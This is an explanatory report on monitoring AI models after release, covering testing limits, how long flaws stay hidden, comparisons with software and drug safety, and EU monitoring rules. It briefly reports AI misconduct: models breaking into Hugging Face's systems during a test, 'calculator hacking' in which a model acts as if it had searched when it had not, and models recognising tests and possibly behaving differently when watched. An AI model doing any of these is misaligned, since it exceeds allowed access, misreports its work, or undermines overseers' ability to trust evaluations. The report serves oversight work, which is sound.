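# Monitoring general-purpose AI after release and documenting its known failures

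## What testing before release can and cannot show

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many products. Large language models, which respond to text with text, are the most familiar example. People in the field call the most capable models of their time frontier models. The organisation that develops and releases a model is its provider. A deployer is an organisation that builds the model into its own product or work, such as a bank with a chat assistant or a software firm whose customers may not know which model its product uses.

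Before releasing a model, providers test its abilities, its behaviour and its safeguards, which are measures such as filters and access limits that stop or limit harmful behaviour or use. This pre-deployment evaluation includes red teaming, a deliberate search for ways to make the system fail. Tests can show that a problem exists, since one reproducible failure is enough to prove it. They can also show roughly how a model compares with its predecessor on the problems the testers thought to include. They cannot show that nothing else is wrong, and some problems are found only after months or years of use. This is the reason for post-deployment monitoring, which means any measurement of an AI system after people have begun to use it.

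### From first test to retirement

Alder is a fictional model with a fictional history. Its provider sells it as an office assistant that can read email and edit calendars, and a mid-sized company has signed up to deploy it. The provider and the company see different parts of Alder, and what they see changes over time.

| Stage | Provider | Deployer | User | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Training data, the model's internals, all test results | Sales material, perhaps an early trial | Nothing | Whatever the law obliges the provider to disclose |
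| Release | Requests that reach its own servers, seldom what becomes of the answers | Logs and complaints from its own product | Single conversations and their consequences | Published documents, reports of serious incidents |
| Updates | What it changed, and tests of the new version | Changed behaviour, often without the reason | Changed behaviour, often with no version number | Revised documents |
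| Retirement | The logs it has kept | Its own records, and the successor's behaviour | A different assistant | Reports already on file |

On release day the provider also publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards. For most outsiders, the card is the only source of information about the first row.

Some providers invite outside testers to examine a model before release. These testers see less than the provider but more than the public. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reports that some of them now get days with a new model instead of weeks, often through one shared connection that limits the number of requests. Models can also cause harm before they are released. The same article describes how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test.

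Regulators rely mostly on written information. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 set transparency requirements for providers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says policymakers still have limited access to information about how developers and deployers test and monitor their systems.

After release, the gaps in monitoring lie between developer and deployer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) maps these gaps for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drawing on 87 papers and three workshops. A developer does not know how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and passes the information on. The deployer may be unable to do so, because activity logs can contain personal data that it cannot lawfully share without consent. Many deployers do not monitor use at all. *The Watchtower Imperative*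 (2026), a paper on testing models throughout their lives, cites figures that put the share of organisations actively monitoring the AI systems they run at less than half, and at only 9% among small firms.

Updates make it harder to say what "the model" is. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, give the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. The provider cannot tell what failed from a complaint that names only "Claude". A single model's behaviour can also change after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive OpenAI models. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one model than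 between one model and the next. Changes in the model's standing instructions and in what people asked may explain some of that variation.

After the provider switches Alder off, nobody can rerun an old failure to study it, and only the records remain. If the provider had published Alder's weights (the numbers that make up the model), copies would keep running where the provider could not see them.

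### Five words for what goes wrong

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, models that act through software tools, on ordinary office tasks in simulated companies. In one task, a manager asks the agent to book 45 minutes with an employee, Quinn, to put her on a formal improvement plan. The agent may book the room but should not put the reason in the meeting title, because everyone in the company can read the calendar.

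Suppose Alder writes it in. Its tendency to do so is a *flaw*, meaning a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has followed. Alder has the flaw from the day of its release, even if no manager makes such a request for a year. A *failure mode* is a recurring, describable way in which a system goes wrong, and many individual failures can share one. The failure mode here might be described as "puts private details where a wider audience can see them", which would also cover Alder mentioning a resignation in a team channel.

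If a nosy colleague can ask Alder to move Quinn's meeting "and give it a clearer title", and then read the answer on the calendar, the flaw is also a *vulnerability*, meaning one that someone can exploit on purpose. If colleagues see the title and Quinn's standing suffers, that is an *incident*, an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. If the manager notices the title and rewrites it before anyone else looks, that is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

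Definitions of an incident vary, and some include near misses. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations, so the title that the manager caught in time would count if it broke company policy. Two organisations with identical experiences can therefore publish different incident totals.

### Why tests miss flaws

Testing before release can miss failures simply because there are too many possible inputs to try. If a vocabulary has 100,000 word-pieces and a request is only 20 pieces long (invented but modest figures), there are 100,000<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>100</sup>, possible strings. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber what any test suite could cover. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) treat exhaustive search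 as out of reach and give trojans, hidden responses that only a particular trigger sets off, as an example of failures that testing can easily miss. Testing can also miss failures that have no hidden trigger but are rare. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a test of 1 million; the chance is about one in ten. A service with a billion conversations a day, another invented figure, would produce that failure about 100 times daily.

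Testing can also miss harmful answers because a model's output varies by chance. A language model normally picks each next word-piece at random from a set of weighted options, so it can refuse a request once and comply with the same request later. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, once with the randomness off and then 10,000 times per request with it on. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Switching the randomness off does not make results fully consistent. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that 5–12% of harmful prompts still got differing verdicts across repeated runs at that setting, partly because of small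 differences in how the hardware does arithmetic and partly because the model that graded the answers was inconsistent.

Those models are small, but the best current ones have the same problem. Li and colleagues gave four current models five attempts at each of 110 office tasks like the one with Quinn. GPT-6 Astra avoided every unsafe action on all five attempts in 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 9.1%. DeepSeek's model was safe at least once on 51.8% of tasks, compared with 46.4% for Gemini, so a tester who kept only the best attempt would have ranked DeepSeek's model higher even though Gemini was more reliably safe. These percentages are not failure rates for everyday office work, because the benchmark was developed from tasks that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already failed in two runs out of three.

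Testers also tend to examine a model on its own, while people use it in a product, through a scaffold. This is the software that feeds the model its instructions, splits up its work and connects it to tools. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers in all. Two of the scaffolds barely changed the average safety score. The third, which cuts a task into pieces and merges the results, lowered it by 7.3 percentage points. The effect varied widely between models. On a benchmark that measures whether a model flatters its user's opinions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

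Part of this is an artefact, as Gringras explains. The scaffold dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up the questions, so the model was in effect sitting a different exam. Even so, a score from one set-up is weak evidence of performance in another, and Alder's provider cannot test every set-up its customers will build. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many consequential harms emerge only once others have built a model into applications and used it at scale.

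Testers look for failures they already have in mind. Casper and colleagues observe systematic differences between the failures developers search for and those that models show after release. *The Watchtower Imperative* attributes this to the make-up of internal red teams, mostly adult technical professionals, who test for what people in their position can conceive of. The paper argues this without measuring it, but at least one case illustrates the blind spot well. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to use their web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". A test suite that sorts answers into known categories has no category for a new kind of misbehaviour like this.

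The last reason is that some models can distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the result describes only its behaviour in tests. To measure how easy this detection is, Williams and colleagues collected transcripts that GPT-5.2 had produced in real ChatGPT conversations and in conventional tests, which ranged from mathematics and coding to scenarios designed to elicit scheming or cheating. A separate run of GPT-5.2 then labelled each transcript as a test or as real traffic. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

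Newer models seem to be better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. The distinction is also present in the internal activity of models that do not state it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in each of six models.

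Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, but it is much less clear how often this changes their behaviour. Li and colleagues measured only the ability to detect tests, though they cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to it and safety-relevant behaviour changed. Test results could be wrong in either direction, since a model might behave well because it has detected a test, or badly because it treats a simulation as having no real consequences.

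### What monitoring is for

Tests built from real conversations can predict some of a model's behaviour after release. The method that Williams and colleagues propose takes conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. The transcripts look like real use because only the last reply is new. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by half or more, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where the two could be compared, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. It would also have caught calculator hacking before release.

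But for a later model, GPT-5.4, the team predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. This seems to be mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the live system closely enough. The method also needs records of how people used the previous model, so the most realistic test before release depends on monitoring of the previous release.

Rao and colleagues say monitoring after release has three purposes. The first is to validate that a system works reliably and as expected in real-world conditions. For Alder, this means checking that meetings are booked in the right room with suitable titles. The second is to track unforeseen outputs and drift, whether caused by the model's randomness or by changes in what people ask of it. The third is to identify unexpected consequences of using AI in new or changing contexts, such as when a company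 that has used Alder only for room bookings connects it to its personnel files.

Providers, and anyone who has to judge them, therefore face three practical questions. The first is what a provider should monitor, since it cannot monitor everything and deployers hold much of the evidence. The second is what it should record so that people can recognise a failure if it happens again. The third is what it may claim about flaws that nobody has found.

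## How long flaws stay hidden

Some flaws stay hidden for months or years of use. A flaw may not have caused a failure yet, it may have caused failures that nobody recognised, or people may have seen the failures without working out why they happen. The fictional assistant Alder, for example, takes no account of who else can read what it writes. This flaw causes no failure until a manager first asks for a sensitive meeting. Even then, people may blame an indiscreet colleague for the revealing title until somebody realises that Alder wrote it. The provider may take longer still to understand why Alder chose that title.

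An invented example shows how much these delays can differ. Suppose a failure happens in one of every billion uses, and people use the model a billion times a day. The failure then happens about once a day, so the average wait for its first occurrence is one day. Suppose also that users recognise and report one occurrence in a thousand. The average wait for a report is then

1 ÷ (failures per use × uses per day × share reported) = 1 ÷ (10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>) = 1,000 days.

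That is about two years and nine months, during which the failure will have happened roughly 1,000 times. The wait can be much shorter or longer than this average. If use is steady and the occurrences are independent, there is a 31% chance that a report arrives in the first year and a 10% chance that none has arrived after 2,300 days (more than six years). If the provider's staff need three reports before they see a pattern, the average wait rises to 3,000 days.

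A deployer with a million uses a day would wait an average of 1,000 days for the first occurrence and about 2,700 years for a report. Only someone who can pool evidence from many deployers has a realistic chance of noticing such a failure. Total use can also mislead, because the relevant measure is exposure, the amount of use in which a flaw could have appeared. For example, a billion conversations about homework could not reveal Alder's habit with meeting titles.

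### Old faults in ordinary software

The best-known evidence on rarely triggered faults is a 1984 analysis by Edward Adams, an IBM researcher, of design errors that customers reported between 1975 and 1980. According to Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), a third of the reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) appears to cite the same data but gives the figure as a third of the faults, not of the reports. These proportions can differ because several customers can report the same fault.

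Customers could report 5,000-year faults within five years because many machines were running at once. Five thousand machines together accumulate 5,000 years of operation every year. Any single customer, though, would probably never encounter most of these faults. Adams concluded that the typical user of long-used software did better to wait for a failure and then have it fixed than to install every available correction, partly because corrections introduce errors of their own.

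The faults that remain in old software tend to be rare ones, because frequent faults appear first and programmers remove them. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054 units. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* is more pessimistic. In its mathematical model, finding even a third of all errors probably takes testing for more than half of a system's useful life.

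Security researchers Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues measured the delays more directly in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), using 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, the Firefox browser and the programming language PHP. They defined a vulnerability's lifetime as the time between the change that introduced it and the change that fixed it. Others had already traced the introducing change by hand for 1,171 of the vulnerabilities. The team estimated it for the rest from each project's change history, a method that is unreliable for a single vulnerability but reasonably accurate for averages.

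The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, a little over four years, and the median was 1,078 days. Project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's browser, to nearly nine in the network tool Tcpdump. These figures include the time needed to write a fix, so they slightly overstate the delay until discovery. But the study leaves out vulnerabilities that were still hidden in 2022, and some of them will have very long lifetimes.

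Most of the lifetimes fitted an exponential distribution, which would mean that a vulnerability has about a 22% chance of being found and fixed in any given year, however long it has already survived. Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* casts some doubt on this with a separate analysis of 2,860 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. The number still unfixed fell steeply for the first 1,000 days and then slowly for more than 16 years. That looks more like the mixture Littlewood and Strigini describe, in which the conspicuous faults are found early and the rest are harder to find.

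Better tools do not necessarily lower the average age of the vulnerabilities people find. Around 2016, open-source projects began widely using modern fuzzers, programs that bombard software with generated inputs until something breaks. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average lifetime of memory-related vulnerabilities in Linux to rise at first, as the fuzzers turned up old ones, and then to drop, but they saw no such pattern. Linux developers were still finding vulnerabilities more than 13 years old, some by fuzzing a part of the kernel that others had already fuzzed. The fuzzers had also found more than 3,000 other Linux bugs, most of which never entered the public catalogue, so the study may understate what the fuzzers achieved.

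### What AI models found in 2026

AI models have since found software flaws that survived all of this. *AI Pentesting Agents* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system. In October 2026, researchers working partly with an OpenAI model found two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, which runs on nearly 70% of websites. Both had existed for decades, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). They may have lasted partly because demonstrating an exploit took an exceptionally complex chain of steps.

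The dates are clearest for a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, the software that starts a machine before its operating system loads. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) traces the error to April 2008. Nobody reported it for 18 years. A Google system then flagged it in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it from the source code alone in early September. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) confirms that the two discoveries were independent. Attackers with similar models might have found it too. Even after the discovery, the fix could take months to reach the machines in use, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026).

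Such stories favour old bugs, because bugs found within a few weeks don't make the news. The case of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, may be more informative. *Myths in R2Land*, by its maintainer, pancake (2026), recounts that the project has more than a million lines of code and had been through years of fuzzing and other automated checks. Early in 2026, pancake fixed everything that an OpenAI bug-finding service had found. In October, a scanner built on Anthropic's Mythos sent 372 more reports. Pancake could test every one and saw no false positives. So even after developers fix everything one good search finds, a better search can still find hundreds of flaws.

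All of these flaws were in ordinary source code, which a model can read line by line. Nobody can yet read a language model's weights that way, so AI systems that search other AI systems for flaws must mostly try inputs and judge the answers, which has the same limits as other testing.

### Drugs after approval

Medicine is a closer parallel in one respect, because doctors, like AI providers, release something whose workings they only partly understand into a population more varied than the one they tested. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reports that most of the trials the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to decide whether to approve a drug enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

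Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and official safety communications. Of the 222 drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one of these events, but only three were withdrawn. The median time from approval to first event was 4.2 years, and half of the first events came between 2.5 and 6 years after approval. Events were about twice as frequent among drugs that the FDA had approved through its accelerated route or close to a review deadline. This association does not show that haste caused the problems.

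The delay looks shorter for newer drugs, but this may be partly because of a broader definition of a safety action. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020, of which 69% later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary new warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Counting them adds events, and probably earlier ones, even if the drugs are no different.

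Both studies measure when the regulator acted, but a drug may have been harming patients long before that. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) measured two of the steps separately. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first published report of a harmful reaction was four years, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal in any country was three years. The first reports came sooner for more recent drugs, but earlier reports did not lead to correspondingly quicker action. The sample contains only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so it can't be used to estimate the delay for a typical side effect.

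### Dated cases from AI

AI has a much shorter history, but several of its well-known flaws have reasonably firm dates. One is the adversarial example, typically an image changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier confidently mislabels it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in December 2013. The networks they fooled included AlexNet, which had started the boom in deep learning by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012.

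KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat it and found that KataGo badly misjudges certain large encircled groups of stones. Human amateurs could then learn to exploit this and win. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but those games rarely exposed the flaw because strong players hardly ever create such positions.

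Early in 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that some entries in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models made the models respond with evasions, insults or answers to a different question. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2020 that GPT-2 could reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. Milad Nasr, Carlini and others later extracted training data from ChatGPT, even though its additional training had made it seem much less likely to reproduce such data.

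| Flaw | Affected model, and when it appeared | When found | By whom | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible changes to an image mislead a classifier | AlexNet, autumn 2012 | December 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues | 1 year |
| A superhuman Go program misjudges encircled groups | KataGo, early 2019 | Around the end of 2022 | Wang, Gleave and colleagues | Nearly 4 years |
| Certain vocabulary entries cause erratic answers | GPT-2, February 2019 | January 2023 | Rumbelow and Watkins | Nearly 4 years |
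| A language model reproduces its training data | GPT-2, February 2019 | December 2020 | Carlini and colleagues | Nearly 2 years |
| A chat assistant does the same | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2023 | Nasr and colleagues | Under 1 year |

Where the researchers gave no date of discovery, the table uses the date of publication, which slightly lengthens the delay. The choice of starting point affects the delay more. Researchers were training networks of AlexNet's general type to read handwriting in 1989, and counting from then would lengthen the delay from one year to 24. For memorised training data, the delay could even be negative, because Carlini and others had shown in 2018, before GPT-2 existed, that smaller language models memorise rare strings. Later work proved that GPT-2 had the same problem.

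These five cases show that flaws can stay hidden for one to four years, even in models that thousands of specialists have studied. They can't be used to estimate the average delay, because they were chosen for their fame. They are famous partly because they surprised people, and flaws found right away seldom make such a list. In February 2023, for example, a student got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to disclose its confidential instructions within days of its launch.

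Researchers made all the discoveries in the table by probing the models, not by following up customers' complaints, and Rumbelow and Watkins were studying something else at the time. The time it took to explain a flaw after finding it also varied widely. People worked out within weeks that the odd vocabulary entries were mostly strings, some of them Reddit usernames, that were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the model's training text. Researchers proposed one explanation for adversarial examples in 2014 and a rather different one in 2019, and they still argue over how much each explains.

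### Faster discovery and shorter-lived models

AI flaws should surface sooner than the older evidence suggests, because models can reach many users quickly and software can search for flaws automatically. A drug may take years to reach a million patients, while a popular model can have that many users on its first day. In the invented example, software that recognised one occurrence in ten, instead of one in a thousand, would cut the average wait from 1,000 days to ten.

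Both work best on failures that ordinary use triggers and that a person or a program can recognise as failures. A large provider has little excuse for a delay of years with such failures. Both help less with flaws like KataGo's, which rarely appear unless someone looks for them, or with harm that no single conversation reveals, such as advice that turns out badly months later. The long delays in software and medicine are a better guide to what remains hidden of these kinds.

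However, providers replace their models quickly. Software engineers can use the same program for decades and fix its faults one by one. A new model may lack some of its predecessor's flaws, but it has new ones, and its record of use starts from zero. If the model in the 1,000-day example stays in service for a year, there is a 69% chance that its provider retires it before anyone reports the failure.

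Retiring a model does not necessarily remove the flaw. GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2, but OpenAI gave it the same vocabulary, including the odd entries. In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo found similar poorly trained entries in models from many other developers. The calculator hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1 was still occurring in GPT-5.4. Researchers tried three defences against KataGo's weakness, one of which replaced the program's underlying type of network, but by 2024 newly trained attackers had beaten them all. Successive models often share training data, methods and components, so a flaw that begins in one of these can reappear in every model built with it.

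This affects how a provider should interpret the few reports it gets. Suppose, varying the invented example, that users report one occurrence in 300 and that the provider replaces the model every year with a successor that inherits the flaw. The provider would then receive about 1.2 reports per model. A team that files reports by model and closes each file when the model is retired would probably see three unrelated oddities in three years. If it compared the reports across versions, it could recognise a single failure mode that had already occurred about a thousand times.

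## What a monitoring plan should contain

A monitoring plan describes what a provider will watch once people use the model and what it will do about what it finds. The provider writes the plan before release, because a team that sets its alarm level after seeing the figures can choose one that the figures do not reach.

Providers have little agreed guidance on how to write a monitoring plan. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in NIST's workshops found it "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", while another did not know what was supposed to happen after somebody detected an anomaly. For each risk or assumption it covers, a useful plan specifies what to monitor, how to monitor it and what to do after detecting an anomaly. It can be a table with one row for each risk or assumption and columns for the signal, data, review interval, alarm threshold, owner, outside access,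 privacy limits and events that force a revision.

### What EU rules require

The EU has separate monitoring rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk AI systems. Neither set spells out a plan in this much detail.

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. Under Measure 3.5, signatories monitor a model after release mainly to find out whether a risk they had judged acceptable may no longer be acceptable. They gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its tools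 and settings allow it to do) and effects. If they sell products built on their own model, they must also monitor it in those products. The measure lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and logging that protects privacy. Signatories must consider the list but need not use every method.

High-risk systems are products with particular uses, such as software that helps employers decide on promotions. Alder would not be in this group if it only booked meetings, but a version sold for ranking staff probably would be. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the act's requirements. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the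 system's technical documentation.

Monitoring under Measure 3.5 checks whether a model's risks are still acceptable, while monitoring under Article 72 checks whether a product still complies with the law. Article 72 requires a document called a monitoring plan. Measure 3.5 does not, but it has rules on access for outside evaluators, which Article 72 lacks.

Their legal status differs as well. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page shows, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 72 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it has little practical effect until the requirements for high-risk systems, on which it mostly depends, also apply. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those requirements. Under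 the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the act lists, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers.

The older text on ai-act-law.eu required the Commission to issue a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced the binding template with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. A provider writing a plan in December 2026 has no official template to copy.

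*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes 20 guidelines under five principles: monitoring should be continuous, calibrated, traceable, inclusive of impact, and protective of privacy by default. The guidelines draw on laws, technical standards and earlier research. The researchers offer them as starting points and have not tested whether providers that follow them find more failures.

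### Assumptions and signals

A provider can build the rows of its plan from risks ("Alder discloses private information") or from assumptions ("Alder hardly ever discloses private information when it books a meeting"). Risks are easier to collect because published lists exist and regulators organise their rules around them. But a risk's name doesn't specify what to measure, whereas evidence can contradict an assumption. Many assumptions are also already written down, because signatories of the European Commission's code must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Each of those conditions can become a row.

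A plan that starts from assumptions leaves out the ones its writers are unaware of making. A provider can look for gaps by comparing its rows with a general list of things to monitor, such as the six categories that Rao and colleagues drew from the literature and the workshops. The examples for Alder in this table are invented.

| Category | Question | Example for Alder | Gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
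| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are meetings in the right room? | Few reliable reference answers; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do bookings fail at busy times? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Do users notice when Alder moves an appointment? | Little is known about who the users are and what they intend |
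| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Can a malicious email make Alder forward files? | Models may behave deceptively when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Does a deployer use Alder to rank staff against its terms of service? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms; rules keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Does Alder fill everyone's week with meetings? | No settled measures of benefit; openly released models are hard to follow |

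Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored. The shares don't measure how dangerous each topic is, but a plan built only from published methods would probably cover security in detail and include very little on how people use the model. Even a plan that fills in all six categories will miss some problems, so it should reserve time for staff to read random conversations without a checklist.

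Each row then needs a signal. The most direct one for Alder is the number of private details that reviewers confirm it has disclosed, but this takes a lot of work because somebody has to judge each case. A proxy, such as how often users rewrite a title that Alder has just written, is easy to collect and available within minutes, but people also rewrite titles to fix the spelling. Workshop participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, if the Alder team has a target for fewer rewritten titles, it can meet the target by making titles harder to edit. A sensible compromise is to watch the proxy every day and regularly compare it with a small sample that people have checked.

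A monitoring plan should also collect human reports to supplement automated signals. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Human reports have their own bias, though. One participant in the NIST workshops expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, so the number of complaints is a poor estimate of how often something goes wrong.

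### Data and privacy

The plan has to state where each signal comes from, because the provider often holds only part of the evidence. Alder's provider can see the title that Alder wrote, but only the deployer knows who can read the calendar. The provider could ask deployers for complete logs, which help it investigate, or for weekly counts, which are easier to share lawfully but are little help in finding causes. Whichever it chooses, the plan should treat missing data as a warning, because in a table of weekly counts, a deployer that has stopped reporting can look just like one that has had no failures.

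Deciding how long to keep the data is harder. Flaws can take years to surface, and the European Commission's code warns that relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of a serious incident. But an attacker could steal any conversation that is stored. Removing names reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way.

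The provider can keep different kinds of data for different lengths of time. It might delete ordinary conversations after a few weeks, keep confirmed failures for some years with the names removed, and keep counts indefinitely. In their guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues also call for a dated record of every model update, safety change and new tool permission, in a form that reveals tampering. This record contains hardly any personal data, and without it nobody can connect a failure in one version with the same failure in the next.

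If people will read conversations, the provider can ask for consent or anonymise them. Consent may allow reviewers to see the whole exchange, but the people who agree may not be typical. Anonymisation can cover everyone, but it removes details that reviewers may need. It makes sense to set privacy limits row by row, because a row about service outages needs no text, while staff who check whether Alder reveals private information have to read some. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that their principles conflict here, because collecting less data makes it harder to trace what led to an incident.

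### Thresholds and owners

Frequent reviews shorten the time a failure can continue unnoticed, but they cost more and produce more false alarms. Staff who receive too many alarms may stop taking them seriously. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that providers set a target for the mean time to detection, in proportion to the risk, and decide in advance on a consequence for missing it, such as an external audit. The mean includes only failures that are eventually detected, so a provider that finds easy failures within an hour and never finds the difficult ones will have an excellent average.

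A threshold can be a number or a matter of judgement. Numerical thresholds are harder to explain away, and outsiders can check whether the provider acted on them. Judgement works better for failures that nobody anticipated, because no one has defined what to count. A plan can use numbers for known failure modes and also let any employee escalate something strange.

Under the guidelines, providers should record how many false and missed alarms they will tolerate. They should recalibrate their thresholds regularly, for example monthly or quarterly, and after major changes to the system. A provider might use recalibration to raise the threshold whenever an alarm is inconvenient, so it should log each change and check that it was justified. Software that filters out repeated alerts must never hide severe ones or new types of anomaly.

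The plan should say who responds when a threshold is crossed. A committee can bring in more kinds of expertise, but a single named owner is less likely to assume that someone else is dealing with the problem. The head of the product usually understands it best and can change it fastest, but also has the most to lose from restricting it. One solution is to let the product head impose a restriction alone, but require a safety officer outside the product team to agree before it is lifted. Whoever is responsible needs the authority to act, because otherwise they can only report the problem to someone else.

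### Outside access and revision

Measure 3.5 is most specific about outside access. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model on the market, to its written reasoning if available, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories are exempt if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. They may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. A signatory's disclosure policy cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days unless the case is exceptional, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

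Outside evaluators may try things that the provider's own staff would not, and they have less reason to play down what they find. But a version without safeguards is the most dangerous one to lose control of. The code allows stricter selection and security for that version, so a provider can give many evaluators access to the ordinary model and only a few access to the one without safeguards.

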